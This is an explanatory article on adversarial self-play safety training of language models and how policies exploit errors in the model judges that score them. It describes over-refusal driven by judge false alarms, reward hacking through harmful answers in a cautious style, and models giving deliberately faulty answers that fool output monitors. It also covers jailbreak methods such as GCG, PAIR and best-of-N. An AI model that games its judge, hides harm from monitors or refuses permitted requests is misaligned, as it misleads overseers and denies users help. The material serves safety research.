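# Adversarial training of language models when the judge is itself a model that can be exploited

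## The training game and the model that scores it

Adversarial training methods make a language model safer by setting it against another model that tries to make it misbehave. The second model, the attacker, writes prompts meant to cause a bad response, such as instructions for a crime or a refusal to help with something harmless, and the model being attacked, the defender, responds. A third model, the judge, reads the exchange and decides who won. Training then shifts both players toward whatever earned them better verdicts. People review few of these exchanges, if any. The players therefore get better at winning verdicts, which makes them better at attack and defence only where the judge is right, and they can also win by finding cases the judge gets wrong.

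### One round of play

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes Self-RedTeam, a system that has all the parts of the training game. Each round starts with a seed, a plain request from a dataset. Half of the 26,000 seeds are harmful ("develop a program that deletes government files") and half only resemble harmful ones ("develop a program that reads public government files"). The attacker rewrites the seed. It should turn a harmful seed into a stealthier request with the same aim, and a harmless seed into a request that looks suspicious but is still innocent. The defender sees only the rewritten prompt and responds to it. WildGuard, a safety classifier, then assigns three yes-or-no labels: whether the prompt is harmful, whether the response is harmful, and whether the response is a refusal.

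Those labels determine the rewards. One part of the defender's reward depends on whether its response is harmful, and another on whether it refused the right requests. The attacker receives the same amounts with the signs reversed.

| Prompt, as labelled | Response, as labelled | Defender: harm part | Defender: refusal part |
|---|---|---|---|
| harmful | refusal | + | + |
| harmful | harmful answer | − | − |
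| harmful | harmless answer, no refusal | + | − |
| harmless | harmless answer | + | + |
| harmless | refusal | + | − |

Training includes harmless seeds because a defender that saw only harmful prompts could win every round by refusing everything. As the third row shows, the defender is penalized for steering a person toward safe information instead of refusing outright. Other groups choose differently, and AdvGame, a system from Meta, rewards its defender for that kind of deflection. Self-RedTeam's attacker also gets a bonus when the rewritten prompt keeps the seed's harmful or harmless character, and a penalty otherwise. Finally, an update changes the model's weights, and the next round begins with slightly different players. Self-RedTeam uses a single model for both roles, while AdvGame and several other systems use two.

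### From a reward to a changed model

The update is a case of reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and reward. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates it with a thermostat that earns a point whenever the room is within two degrees of the target. At first it switches the heater on and off at random. Over many trials it learns to turn the heater on when the room is cold and off when it is warm, because that earns more points. Such a rule is called a policy. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2025) describes a language model as a policy too, one that assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt. Its training starts from a capable model instead of a random one, and a single score usually covers the whole response. The update makes high-scoring responses more probable and low-scoring ones less so. The procedure never shows the model a correct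 response or examines why a response scored well.

A score needs something to compare it with. Older methods trained a second large network to predict how much reward to expect. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which trained one policy on mathematics problems, introduced a cheaper way that many attacker–defender systems have since taken over, group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The policy writes a group of responses to the same prompt, the judge scores each, and the average of the group serves as the yardstick. The advantage of response *i*, the number that says how strongly to reinforce it, is

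A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

*DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64 responses, but the arithmetic is easier to follow with a group of eight. If one response earns 1 and seven earn 0, the mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the response that earned 1 gets an advantage of about +2.6 and each of the others gets about −0.4. If all eight earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group provides no signal for updating the policy, as *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) points out.

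Both players in a game can learn this way. In *MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026), the defender writes a group of responses to one attack. The attacker then writes a group of attacks from one seed, and the defender answers each one.

Most of these methods also keep the policy close to the original model by penalizing the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from the original model's. The divergence is zero when the two models behave identically. The larger the penalty, the more extra reward the policy needs to offset a move away from the original.

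### What can serve as a judge

Chess doesn't need a model as judge, because its rules determine who won. A program can also check an arithmetic answer against the known answer or run code against tests, but there is no mechanical test for whether a response is harmful. In the AdvGame paper, *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) note that safety lacks a ground truth, that violations are partly subjective, and that judges score inconsistently across contexts.

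The need for a judge model is greatest when training the attacker. *Secure Tug-of-War (SecTOW)* (2025) trains models that read images as well as text. Its defender learns from examples already labeled for whether to refuse, so a fixed rule can assign the reward. The attacker writes new prompts, which have no labels, so SecTOW uses a separate safety model to decide whether the attack worked.

People could give these verdicts, and probably better ones, but training requires too many. *DeepSeekMath* used about 144,000 questions, and one pass over them with 64 responses per question would take more than nine million verdicts.

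The simplest judge to set up is a general language model with written instructions. *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives such a model a list of prohibited uses and has it rate each response from 1, for a refusal or a safe redirection, to 5, for a response that does exactly what the attacker wanted. A prompted judge can also compare two responses and pick the better one.

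A safety classifier, such as WildGuard or Qwen3Guard (the classifier in *MAGIC*), is trained for the narrower job of sorting text into a fixed set of labels. Researchers still have to decide how to count each label. Qwen3Guard has a label for "controversial" responses, and Wen and colleagues count everything under it as harmful. That makes the judge stricter, so it will miss fewer harmful responses but flag more harmless ones.

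In the narrow sense, a reward model is trained on examples or human preferences to output a score. In the most common version, people choose between two responses to the same prompt, and training fits the scores r_A and r_B so that the probability of preferring response A to response B is σ(r_A − r_B), where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to between 0 and 1. Only the difference between the scores matters. Training a language model against a reward model learned from human labels goes back at least to *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), which also used a KL penalty. Many papers use the term "reward model" more loosely for any judge, including an off-the-shelf classifier.

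Judges also differ in their inputs. The judge in *CHASE* (2026), an attacker–defender system, compares the defender's response with the intent of the original seed, so an attacker that switches to an easier topic should receive little reward. On 100 pairs, its scores had a correlation of 0.841 with human ratings. That is good agreement, but it leaves room for disagreements, and a policy produces far more than 100 responses during training, which gives it many chances to come across them.

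### The score and what it stands for

The intended objective is what the designers want, such as responses that really are safe and helpful, and the judge's score is a proxy for it. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) describes this setup for a single policy and a reward model. Nobody can compute the true reward, so training raises the proxy in the hope that the true reward rises with it. Judge exploitation, a form of reward hacking, occurs when a policy raises its score through the judge's errors without serving the intended objective. Lambert distinguishes this from ordinary overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and does worse on new ones. A policy that exploits its judge may still score very well on new examples, because the flaw is in the judge's scoring.

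A safety judge can make two kinds of error. In a missed harm, which favours the defender, the judge calls a harmful response safe. For example, a user asks for a stronger bathroom cleaner and the response recommends mixing bleach with ammonia, which gives off toxic gas, but the judge takes this for ordinary household advice. In a false alarm, which favours the attacker, the judge calls a harmless response harmful. Lambert reproduces an early chatbot's refusal to explain how to "kill" a Linux process, which only means stopping a program. A judge with the same confusion would mark the correct answer as dangerous.

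Group-based training can give a rare judging error a lot of weight. If the judge catches seven of eight harmful responses to one attack, the eighth is the only one rewarded and gets an advantage of about +2.6. In a group where seven of the eight responses are safe and the judge gets them all right, each safe response gets only about +0.4. A single error will not change a model much, but an error that the judge repeats on every response of a certain style can.

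A judge that labels more than the response can make more kinds of mistakes. In Self-RedTeam, an attacker might disguise a harmful request so well that WildGuard labels the prompt harmless. A defender that rightly refuses then loses the refusal part of its reward, although the attacker is also penalized for seeming to have turned a harmful seed prompt into a harmless one.

The term "false positive" can describe a judge that is too strict or one that is too lenient, because papers differ on what "positive" means. For a safety classifier, "positive" normally means harmful, so a false positive is a false alarm. Wen and colleagues use the term for the defender's own mistake of refusing a safe query. For a judge that checks answers to mathematics problems, "positive" means correct, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts.

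### Games, equilibria and the move to joint training

A game is zero-sum when one player's gain is the other's loss. Wang and colleagues convert their judge's 1-to-5 rating *s* into a reward of (*s* − 1)/4 for the attacker and (5 − *s*)/4 for the defender, so a rating of 4 gives them 0.75 and 0.25. The two rewards always add up to 1, which is equivalent to adding up to 0 because a constant doesn't change either player's incentives. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies where neither player can do better by changing only its own policy, such as both players in rock-paper-scissors choosing each move a third of the time. In the training game, doing better means getting more reward from the judge, so the judge's errors are part of the game and can affect its equilibrium. When the judge misses a harm, the defender gains as much reward as the attacker loses.

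Games scored by a model fall into two families, attacker against defender and debate. In debate, two models argue for competing answers before a judge, and each can point out flaws in the other's arguments. Much of what researchers know about exploitable judges comes from a simpler setting with one policy, one judge and no opponent.

Researchers originally trained attackers and defenders separately. Paulus and colleagues describe the standard procedure as a cycle in which researchers train an attacker to write adversarial prompts, train the defender to resist them, and repeat until the results settle. Liu and colleagues object that the attacker specialises in the weaknesses of a frozen model in each cycle, while the defender always lags behind. Their own comparison partly supports this. They used GPT-4o to sort attacks into 35 types and found that 86.3% relied on a single tactic when the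 attacker trained against a fixed defender. When the defender kept learning, no tactic made up more than 30%.

In joint online training, both players learn from exchanges generated during training. The approach spread with Self-RedTeam and AdvGame, which first appeared in 2025, and *MAGIC* and *CHASE*, which followed in 2026. The methods still differ in when they update the players. AdvGame updates both in the same step, while *MAGIC* alternates, freezing one while the other trains.

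## What an equilibrium guarantees when a model keeps score

Joint training of an attacker and a defender has no natural end, because each improvement in one changes the other's task. Liu and colleagues justify it by proving that if Self-RedTeam's attacker and defender reach a Nash equilibrium, the defender responds safely to every prompt the attacker could write. The proof counts a response as safe when the reward model scores it as safe. If the reward model makes mistakes, a defender at equilibrium can still give harmful answers to some prompts and needlessly refuse others.

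### The theorem and its proof

The theorem concerns a simplified game. The attacker's policy π_A produces a prompt y_A, the defender's policy π_D produces a response y_D, and the judge gives the pair a score r(y_A, y_D) between −1 and 1. An unsafe response scores −1. A safe one scores 0 or more, depending on how helpful it is. The defender tries to raise the average score and the attacker tries to lower it, which gives the objective

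min over π_A, max over π_D, of E[r(y_A, y_D)],

where E is the average over the prompts and responses that the two policies produce. According to Theorem 1, the defender's score at a Nash equilibrium is at least 0 for every possible prompt.

The proof assumes that a bare refusal always scores 0, because it is safe but doesn't help the person asking. Suppose the equilibrium defender gave an unsafe response to some prompt. The attacker could send that prompt every time and bring the average score down to −1. An equilibrium attacker does at least that well, so the average score at the equilibrium would be −1. But then the defender could raise its score to 0 by refusing everything. Neither player can improve its score by changing only its own strategy at a Nash equilibrium, so the defender must respond safely to every prompt.

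The guarantee covers prompts that the attacker never sends, which no list of test attacks can do. It has limits even with a perfect judge. Liu and colleagues point out that the theorem describes an equilibrium but doesn't show that training will reach one. Wen and colleagues add that it guarantees safety only on average when the defender picks its responses partly at random, as language models usually do. For example, a defender might answer a certain prompt well nine times in ten, scoring 0.5 each time, and unsafely the tenth time, scoring −1. Its average score is 0.35, which satisfies the theorem.

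Wen and colleagues prove a stronger result for a subgame perfect equilibrium, where the defender must respond as well as possible to each prompt, including prompts the attacker never sends. Such a defender gives only responses that earn the highest score available for that prompt. Every prompt has some refusal or other safe reply that scores at least 0, so everything the defender writes also scores at least 0. This guarantee is also about the score, because they define safety as a non-negative reward for the defender.

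### What the trained system achieved

Self-RedTeam's reward is more complicated than the single score in the theorem. It includes harm and refusal parts, a bonus for the attacker for keeping the seed's intent, and a reward for both players for correct formatting. Liu and colleagues treat the bonus and the formatting reward as soft constraints. The more heavily training penalizes violations, the closer the solution comes to an equilibrium of a game with strict rules.

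The bonus depends only on whether a request is labeled harmful or harmless, so an attacker can replace one harmful request with another and still receive the bonus. Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a frozen defender, and it kept writing about disinformation campaigns regardless of the seed.

They trained five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Success is usually measured by the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attacks that a judge counts as producing a harmful response. On the disguised harmful requests in the WildJailbreak dataset, the ASR against Qwen2.5-14B fell from 74.2% to 37.2%. The model still complied with 96.9% of harmless requests written to look harmful, down from 99.2%. Training a defender on fixed attacks, with the same extra chat data, lowered the ASR only to 50.5%, so training against a changing attacker helped. The ASR also fell from 21.8% to 10.8%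 against PAIR, an automated attack that keeps refining its prompt. A classifier other than WildGuard judged the PAIR attacks, so the gains don't all come from WildGuard's quirks.

The gains still fall well short of the theorem's guarantee. The share of responses that WildGuard called harmless settled near 100% during training, yet more than a third of the WildJailbreak attacks succeeded against the finished 14-billion-parameter model. The attacker had mostly stopped finding attacks that worked, although many existed. A high win rate in training is therefore weak evidence that the defender is safe against other attacks, even if the judge's verdicts are correct.

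### A small game with a fallible judge

The next table uses invented numbers to show how judge errors work. The judge's score sets the rewards, and the players never see the true value.

| Prompt | Defender's response | Judge's score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| harmful | refusal | 0 | 0 |
| harmful | openly harmful answer | −1 | −1 |
| harmful | harmful answer in a cautious style | +0.5 | −1 |
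| harmless | refusal | 0 | 0 |
| harmless | good answer that looks dangerous | −1 | +1 |

The cautious style might surround working instructions with warnings and a reminder to consult a professional. The judge misses the harm and gives some credit for helpfulness. Theorem 1 excludes the openly harmful answer, whose score is negative, but it allows the cautious one.

Training even favours harmful answers written in the cautious style. Suppose the defender writes eight responses to the harmful prompt, six refusals and two of these harmful answers. The average score is 0.125. Under the group-based method, each harmful answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each refusal about −0.58, so the update makes the defender less likely to refuse. At a subgame perfect equilibrium, the defender gives only the cautious harmful answer, because it has the highest score. The stronger theorem gives a worse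 result here because it requires the defender to fully exploit the judge's error.

The attacker's job is to find harmful behaviour, but its reward is the defender's score with the sign reversed, which trains it not to expose the problem. It gets −0.5 when a prompt draws the cautious harmful answer and 0 when a prompt draws a refusal. If it writes eight prompts from one seed, and two draw the harmful answer while six draw refusals, the two get an advantage of −1.73 and the six get +0.58. The attacker therefore learns to avoid the prompts that draw the harmful answer. Once it stops sending them, the defender gets no further training on them, so nothing in the game corrects what the defender has learned.

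A false alarm has the opposite effect. The attacker gains 1 whenever the defender gives the good answer to the harmless prompt, so it sends more prompts of that kind. The defender loses 1 for answering and nothing for refusing, so it learns to refuse. The attacker then gains nothing more from these prompts, but the refusals persist because the defender would lose 1 each time it went back to the good answer.

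At the end of training, no response in this game scores below 0, as the theorem requires. But the defender refuses a request it should have answered, because the judge wrongly flags the answer as harmful. It would still give a harmful answer to a prompt that the attacker no longer sends, because the judge misses the harm. The exchanges from late in training also give a misleading picture of the judge, because a sample of them will contain few missed harms, however often the judge would miss them on prompts chosen in some other way.

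Real systems limit which attacks the attacker can abandon, because the dataset supplies its seeds. The attacker can stop rewriting requests in a particular way, but it doesn't choose their topics. Self-RedTeam also passes half of its seeds to the defender unchanged, so the defender continues to see plain harmful requests. However, the same judge scores the responses, so a harmful answer still earns a reward if the judge fails to detect it.

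### The same errors under Self-RedTeam's reward

Self-RedTeam adds a reward for harmlessness to a reward for refusing the right requests, so one wrong label doesn't always change which response earns the highest reward. The sums below follow from its published rules if each part counts for 1. "Answering" means a harmful answer to a harmful prompt, or a good answer to a harmless one.

| Prompt | What the judge gets wrong | Reward for answering | Reward for refusing |
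|---|---|---|---|
| harmful | nothing | −2 | +2 |
| harmful | calls the answer harmless | 0 | +2 |
| harmful | calls the prompt harmless | 0 | 0 |
| harmful | calls both harmless | +2 | 0 |
| harmless | nothing | +2 | 0 |
| harmless | calls the answer harmful | 0 | 0 |
| harmless | calls the prompt harmful | 0 | +2 |
| harmless | calls both harmful | −2 | +2 |

A refusal here can receive the maximum reward, instead of the theorem's 0. That makes missed harms harder to exploit, since a harmful answer beats a refusal only when WildGuard misclassifies both the prompt and the answer. But the two mistakes may well occur together. If an attacker presents a request for malware as a security exercise, the answer may be written as one too, and the disguise can hide the purpose of both.

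The reward gives less protection against needless refusals. When WildGuard mistakes a harmless prompt for a harmful one, refusing gets a higher reward than a good answer, even if WildGuard labels the answer correctly. Such mistakes are likely because the attacker is instructed to make harmless seeds look suspicious.

If WildGuard mislabels a harmful prompt as harmless but correctly labels the answer as harmful, the defender still gets a reward of 0, the same as for refusing. A non-negative reward therefore doesn't even show that WildGuard labelled the response safe.

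When WildGuard mislabels a prompt, the attacker receives a penalty instead of the bonus for keeping the seed's intent. For harmless seeds this is useful, because it discourages rewrites that cause false alarms. For harmful seeds it is a drawback, because an attack that hides its purpose well enough to deceive WildGuard is treated as one that has lost its purpose. This gives the attacker another incentive to stop writing such attacks. AdvGame sets the defender's reward differently. As Paulus and colleagues describe it, the dataset's label for the seed determines whether the defender should have helped, provided that a judge finds the rewritten prompt faithful to the seed.

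Over-refusal does appear in experiments, but none of the following runs isolates false alarms as the cause. When Liu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B by self-play without a private reasoning step, it complied with only 52.8% of harmless prompts that looked harmful, compared with 93.6% under their full method. When Wen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on plain harmful prompts without an attacker, its compliance with harmless prompts of this kind fell from 99.2% to 49.6%. With their full attacker–defender game, it was 96.8%. Harmless seeds are meant to prevent this kind of over-refusal, which can arise even if the judge labels every response correctly.

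### Equilibria that a perfect judge would allow

Even if a perfect judge corrected every wrong score in these tables, the defender could still be useless. In *The Attacker in the Mirror*, La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) keep the theorem's assumptions and find equilibria at two extremes: a defender that refuses everything, and an ideal defender, or oracle, that handles every malicious prompt safely and gives the most helpful answer to every other prompt.

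A defender that refuses everything and a defender that is an oracle can both occur at equilibrium because the attacker sends only malicious prompts. A harmless prompt would let a helpful defender score above 0, which would lower the attacker's score, while no response to a malicious prompt scores above 0. On malicious prompts, always refusing scores as well as being an oracle. The two defenders behave differently only on harmless prompts, which the attacker never sends, so the rewards don't favor either one during training.

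The formal argument for the always-refuse case is narrower than this outline. La Malfa and colleagues consider only attackers close to a reference policy that already concentrates on prompts where answering brings no gain. They prove that a small change in the attacker's policy changes the defender's average score only slightly, by at most twice the total variation distance between the old and new policies. That distance is half the sum of the absolute changes in the prompts' probabilities. Even a slight gain from answering would break the equilibrium, so they also assume that the attacker's policy leaves the defender no such gain.

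The result applies to the theorem's game more than to Self-RedTeam as trained. Half of the seeds in Self-RedTeam are harmless, and when the judge labels them correctly, a refusal earns 2 less than a good answer. The trained models are far from refusing everything. When La Malfa and colleagues tested Self-RedTeam on the harmless questions in XSTest, a benchmark for over-refusal, compliance fell by two or three percentage points at each model size, for example from 91.2% to 88.8% for the 7-billion-parameter model. False alarms would strengthen the incentive to refuse, because they cancel the advantage of a good answer on the harmless prompts, which are meant to discourage refusal.

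A KL penalty is another way to rule out some equilibria. Paulus and colleagues show that when both players pay one, the game has a single equilibrium, at least for idealised policies that can set the probability of each output independently. For a given prompt, the equilibrium defender gives each response a probability proportional to

(its probability under the original model) × exp(score / β),

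where β is the strength of the penalty. A single equilibrium can still be a bad one. Suppose that, on the harmful prompt in the invented game, the original model refuses 90% of the time and gives each kind of harmful answer 5% of the time. With β = 1, the equilibrium defender gives the cautious harmful answer about 8% of the time. With β = 0.1, it does so about 89% of the time. The strong penalty limits how far the defender exploits the judge, but it also holds back improvement where the judge is right. At β = 1 the defender still gives the openly harmful answer about 2% of the time, so the guarantee that every single response is safe no longer holds exactly.

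### One set of weights for two opponents

Self-RedTeam uses one model as both attacker and defender, which causes problems unrelated to the judge. Paulus and colleagues object that a model that can write harmful attacks when prompted is already unsafe as a defender. They also warn that the shared model may refuse to write attacks, which would make the defender's task trivial.

La Malfa and colleagues examine the updates. When the defender resists an attack, training makes the safe response more probable and the attack less probable. When an attack succeeds, training reinforces the attack and suppresses the response it drew. A separate attacker would also move away from attacks that fail, but its updates would leave the defender's weights alone. In a shared model, each role's update alters the other role too. For a small defender update with step size η, the attacker's expected reward changes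 by approximately

η × (attacker's gradient · defender's gradient),

where a gradient is the direction in which changing the weights would improve that role fastest, and the dot is the inner product. If the directions conflict, training the defender directly makes the attacker worse. La Malfa and colleagues argue that the two roles then settle into "self-consistency", in which the attacks put little pressure on the defender.

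Wang and colleagues, who also train one model in both roles, take the opposite view. They argue that opposed rewards stabilise training, prevent degenerate solutions in which both roles appear to improve at once, and force the model to become good at both. La Malfa and colleagues agree that sharing weights makes training more stable, but think the loss of adversarial pressure outweighs this benefit.

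Their alternative, Anchored Bipolicy Self-Play (ABS), keeps most of the efficiency of a single model. It freezes the original weights and gives each role its own trained adapter, a set of small matrices that modify the model's computations. In the main configurations, each adapter adds about 1% to 3% to the parameter count. The attacker can then change without altering the defender. WildGuard and the reward rules stay the same.

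La Malfa and colleagues compared the methods by having each method's attacker rewrite 100 harmful requests, then sending the rewrites to the other method's defender. They also tested both attackers against the original Qwen2.5 model. GPT-5.4 judged whether each response gave substantive harmful help.

| Attacker | Defender | ASR, 3 billion parameters | ASR, 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
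| ABS | Self-RedTeam | 17% | 18% |
| Self-RedTeam | ABS | 6% | 6% |
| ABS | original model | 35% | 24% |
| Self-RedTeam | original model | 18% | 9% |

The tests against the original model hold the defender fixed, and they point to a stronger attacker. The cross-play results in the top two rows can't separate a strong attacker from a weak defender, since both change. Each test used 100 requests, so the exact sizes of the gaps are uncertain. GPT-5.4's analysis of the transcripts found that, at 3 billion parameters, Self-RedTeam's attacker often produced advice about improving the prompt instead of an attack, which explains part of the gap. The ABS attacks were also much longer, at about 233 tokens (word fragments) against 59 for the smaller model.

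A stronger attacker didn't always produce a safer defender. On WildJailbreak, the ABS defender had a lower attack success rate (ASR) than Self-RedTeam's at 3 billion parameters (72.1% against 88.5%), but a higher one at 14 billion (70.6% against 66.1%). These figures are much higher than those Liu and colleagues report for Self-RedTeam on the same benchmark, so they are useful only for comparing the two methods. Training with adapters was also less stable. One run at 7 billion parameters collapsed, and its ASR on WildJailbreak rose to 100%. Collapsed models typically wrote strings of exclamation marks, so a high ASR after a collapse doesn't show that the model gave dangerous help.

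Other systems separate the players completely. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest published example, in which OpenAI trained one attacker against many different defenders at once and gave no reward for attacks that broke the rules.

Separate weights don't ensure that training reaches an equilibrium either. *DACE* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) calls the safe equilibrium idealised and describes two ways training falls short of it. The attacker can collapse onto a few rewarding strategies, and the defender can forget how to resist attacks it once handled. Either problem could occur even with a perfect judge. *DACE* measures collapse by how unevenly the attacks are spread across a grid of 12 kinds of harm and 10 styles of attack. It measures forgetting by replaying old successful attacks and checking whether the attack success rate has risen.

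The remedies Yu and colleagues propose still depend on the judge. The attacker gets a bonus for strategies that have been rare so far, and half that bonus even when the attack fails. This gives it some reason to return to prompts it would otherwise abandon, including those where the judge misses the harm. The defender would still be rewarded for its harmful answers to those prompts. To prevent forgetting, Yu and colleagues store successful attacks and mix them into the defender's later training. Only attacks the judge counts as successful are stored, so an attack is left out if the judge misses the harm, while a false alarm can be stored and reused in later rounds.

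## The errors safety judges make on adversarial output

The damage from a judge's errors depends on how often it makes them on the kind of text the players write. Developers usually check a judge against human labels on a fixed test set, where agreement is often high. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 repeated that check on responses to attacks. Their judges score a fixed set of outputs and no policy learns from the verdicts, so the results show which errors exist before training starts, but not which ones a policy would find during training.

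### An audit of responses that one judge had flagged

For *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) collected human labels for 6,642 responses to 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard benchmark. The responses came from four models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Some were sampled by repeating the plain request many times, and others were produced by four automated attacks: GCG, which searches for a string of characters that makes the model comply; GCG-REINFORCE, which guides that search with a judge's verdicts; PAIR, in which an attacker model refines its prompt; and best-of-N, which tries up to 10,000 slightly altered copies of the request.

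Annotators rated each response for willingness to comply, from 1 (explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and responses rated 3 or higher counted as harmful. They ignored accuracy, so instructions that would fail in practice could still count as harmful. The researchers rechecked 90 labels from outside annotators and agreed with 95% of them on whether the response was harmful.

The audit examines three differences between a judge's usual test data and the responses it grades in attack research. Attacks can distort the text (attack shift), each model has its own way of writing (model shift), and some subjects are harder to judge than others (data shift). Subtle propaganda, for example, may be harder to recognise than explicit violence. Schwinn and colleagues tested four judges built for safety work on a subset of 2,746 responses, half of them harmful, so guessing would be right 50% of the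 time.

The HarmBench classifier correctly judged 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's responses to plain requests and 58% of Gemma-27B's, so the difficulty of judging depends on the model that wrote the response as well as on the attack. It also depends on the request, since the judges averaged 70% accuracy on the 41 requests they handled best but 57% or 53% over all 100 (the paper gives both figures).

The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) measures how well a judge ranks responses, regardless of its threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful response scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For JailJudge, one of the four judges, the AUROC on Llama-3.1-8B's responses ranged from 0.48 under GCG-REINFORCE to 0.64 under GCG, so changing the judge's threshold would not help much.

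All of these figures describe a selected set of responses. To save money, Schwinn and colleagues had people label only responses that another judge, a version of StrongREJECT, had already flagged as harmful. People found 1,437 of the 6,642 harmful (22%), so the other 78% were false alarms. (The paper swaps the two percentages.) The most common human rating was 1, an explicit refusal.

The selection removes the easy cases, which are mostly plain refusals. If a judge correctly labels 900 plain refusals and half of 100 contested responses, its accuracy is 95% overall but 50% on the contested ones. A judge can therefore have high agreement in ordinary tests and near-chance accuracy in this audit. The contested responses matter most for the attacker's training, because its reward comes from flagged responses. But the audit can't measure how many harmful responses StrongREJECT missed, and those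 errors favour the defender.

Other judges do much better on hard cases. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) tested six judges on 330 responses from GPT-4o mini, none of them an explicit refusal. People counted 73 as successful attacks. The best judge, JADES, splits the harmful request into weighted sub-questions and scores the response on each. It agreed with people on 95.2% of the responses and wrongly flagged only 3.9% of the failed attacks. The JailbreakBench judge, which gives a single overall verdict, was right on 85.5% of the responses, but a judge that called every attack a failure would have been right on 78%. Only 64.7% of the responses it flagged were successful attacks. Both judges used the same 27-billion-parameter model, so the difference comes from the scoring procedure. Mu's test is easier in one respect, because the responses weren't chosen based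 on any judge's mistakes.

### Correcting a success rate for false alarms

A judge's precision is the share of its flags that are correct. Schwinn and colleagues use it to correct the reported ASR:

corrected ASR = reported ASR × precision.

Correcting for the judge's precision can reverse the ranking of attacks. If one attack has a reported ASR of 90% and the judge's precision on its outputs is 20%, its corrected ASR is 18%. If another has a reported ASR of 50% and a precision of 60%, its corrected ASR is 30%. Similarly, in one of the audit's comparisons, best-of-N had the highest reported ASR of all the attacks but the lowest corrected ASR.

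Best-of-N is especially exposed to false positives because an attack usually counts as successful if the judge flags any of its outputs. *Escaping Alignment* (2026), which studies repeated sampling, found that almost all the successes its Granite judge counted on the 20 hardest prompts were false. The judge wrongly flagged about 1.4% of the responses to those prompts. At that rate, 50 attempts have a roughly even chance of producing at least one false positive, and 500 will almost certainly produce one, even if the model never complies.

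Schwinn and colleagues recommend collecting several flagged responses before declaring that an attack worked. If each flag is correct with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *N* flagged responses is truly harmful is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

If each flag has a 22% chance of being wrong (*p* = 0.22), the chance that at least one is wrong is 71% for five flags and 92% for ten. These figures assume that the errors are independent, and that assumption is weakest for the hardest prompts. If the model always refuses a prompt and the judge sometimes mistakes its way of refusing for compliance, all ten flags will be wrong.

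In the audit, humans rated the flagged responses about as harmful late in an attack's optimisation as early on. Schwinn and colleagues suggest that these attacks break down the model's refusal without making its answers more harmful. Their sample probably included few of the early failures, since it contained only flagged responses.

### Harmful-sounding answers that are no use

Some false alarms are refusals that the judge misreads as compliance. A human audit in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) also found that a judge labelled many refusals as compliance but few compliant responses as refusals. Other false alarms are responses that engage with the request but give no real help.

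Researchers call these empty jailbreaks, after *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024), which argued that developers often exaggerate their attacks' success. An earlier version of that paper identified low-quality responses as the largest source of the exaggeration. *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (2026) attributes the problem partly to the attacks, which fill the response with irrelevant material and pull it away from the original request.

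A defender can also produce such answers without any distortion from the attack. Panfilov, Kortukov and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs*, found that some leading models respond to harmful requests with text that sounds dangerous but contains subtle errors that make it harmless in practice. More capable models did this better. The answers fooled every output-only monitor tested. Linear probes, simple classifiers applied to a model's internal activations, detected them reliably, but the judges in the training games described so far read only text.

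In an attacker–defender game, an answer of this kind gives the attacker a full reward for a prompt that obtained nothing useful. It also penalises the defender, and whether that is a mistake depends on the intended objective. Under the labelling rules of *A Coin Flip for Safety*, an answer with faulty instructions counts as harmful because the model tried to comply. *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* scores the accuracy and substance of the answer, so the same text would score much lower. Precision figures from studies that define harm differently are therefore not directly comparable.

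*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) describes a "concreteness" bias in general-purpose judges, which prefer answers with numbers and technical terms even when those answers are worse. A safety judge with this bias may more often mistake a worthless answer for real assistance.

### Missed harms and the effect of a cautious tone

Multiplying the reported attack success rate (ASR) by precision doesn't correct for harmful responses that the judge misses. That correction also requires recall, the share of harmful responses that the judge flags. The reported ASR equals the true ASR multiplied by recall and divided by precision, so a judge with low recall can make a vulnerable model look safe.

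*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) measured both on 596 HarmBench responses, each with three human labels. The judges were the HarmBench classifier and small general models given a short instruction to answer yes or no. The last column below follows from Gao's other figures.

| Judge | Precision | Recall | ASR on the same responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| majority of three people | – | – | 45% |
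| HarmBench classifier | 83.5% | 97.4% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, prompted | 81.0% | 64.8% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted | 94.0% | 17.4% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, prompted | 88.9% | 5.9% | 3% |

The precision correction works well for the classifier, giving an estimate of 44%, but for the prompted Qwen2.5-7B it lowers an estimate that is already far too low. If these judges set the rewards in a game, the classifier would sometimes reward the attacker for a harmless response, and the two Qwen judges would reward the defender for most harmful ones. Gao didn't tune the instructions, so better wording might raise the recall.

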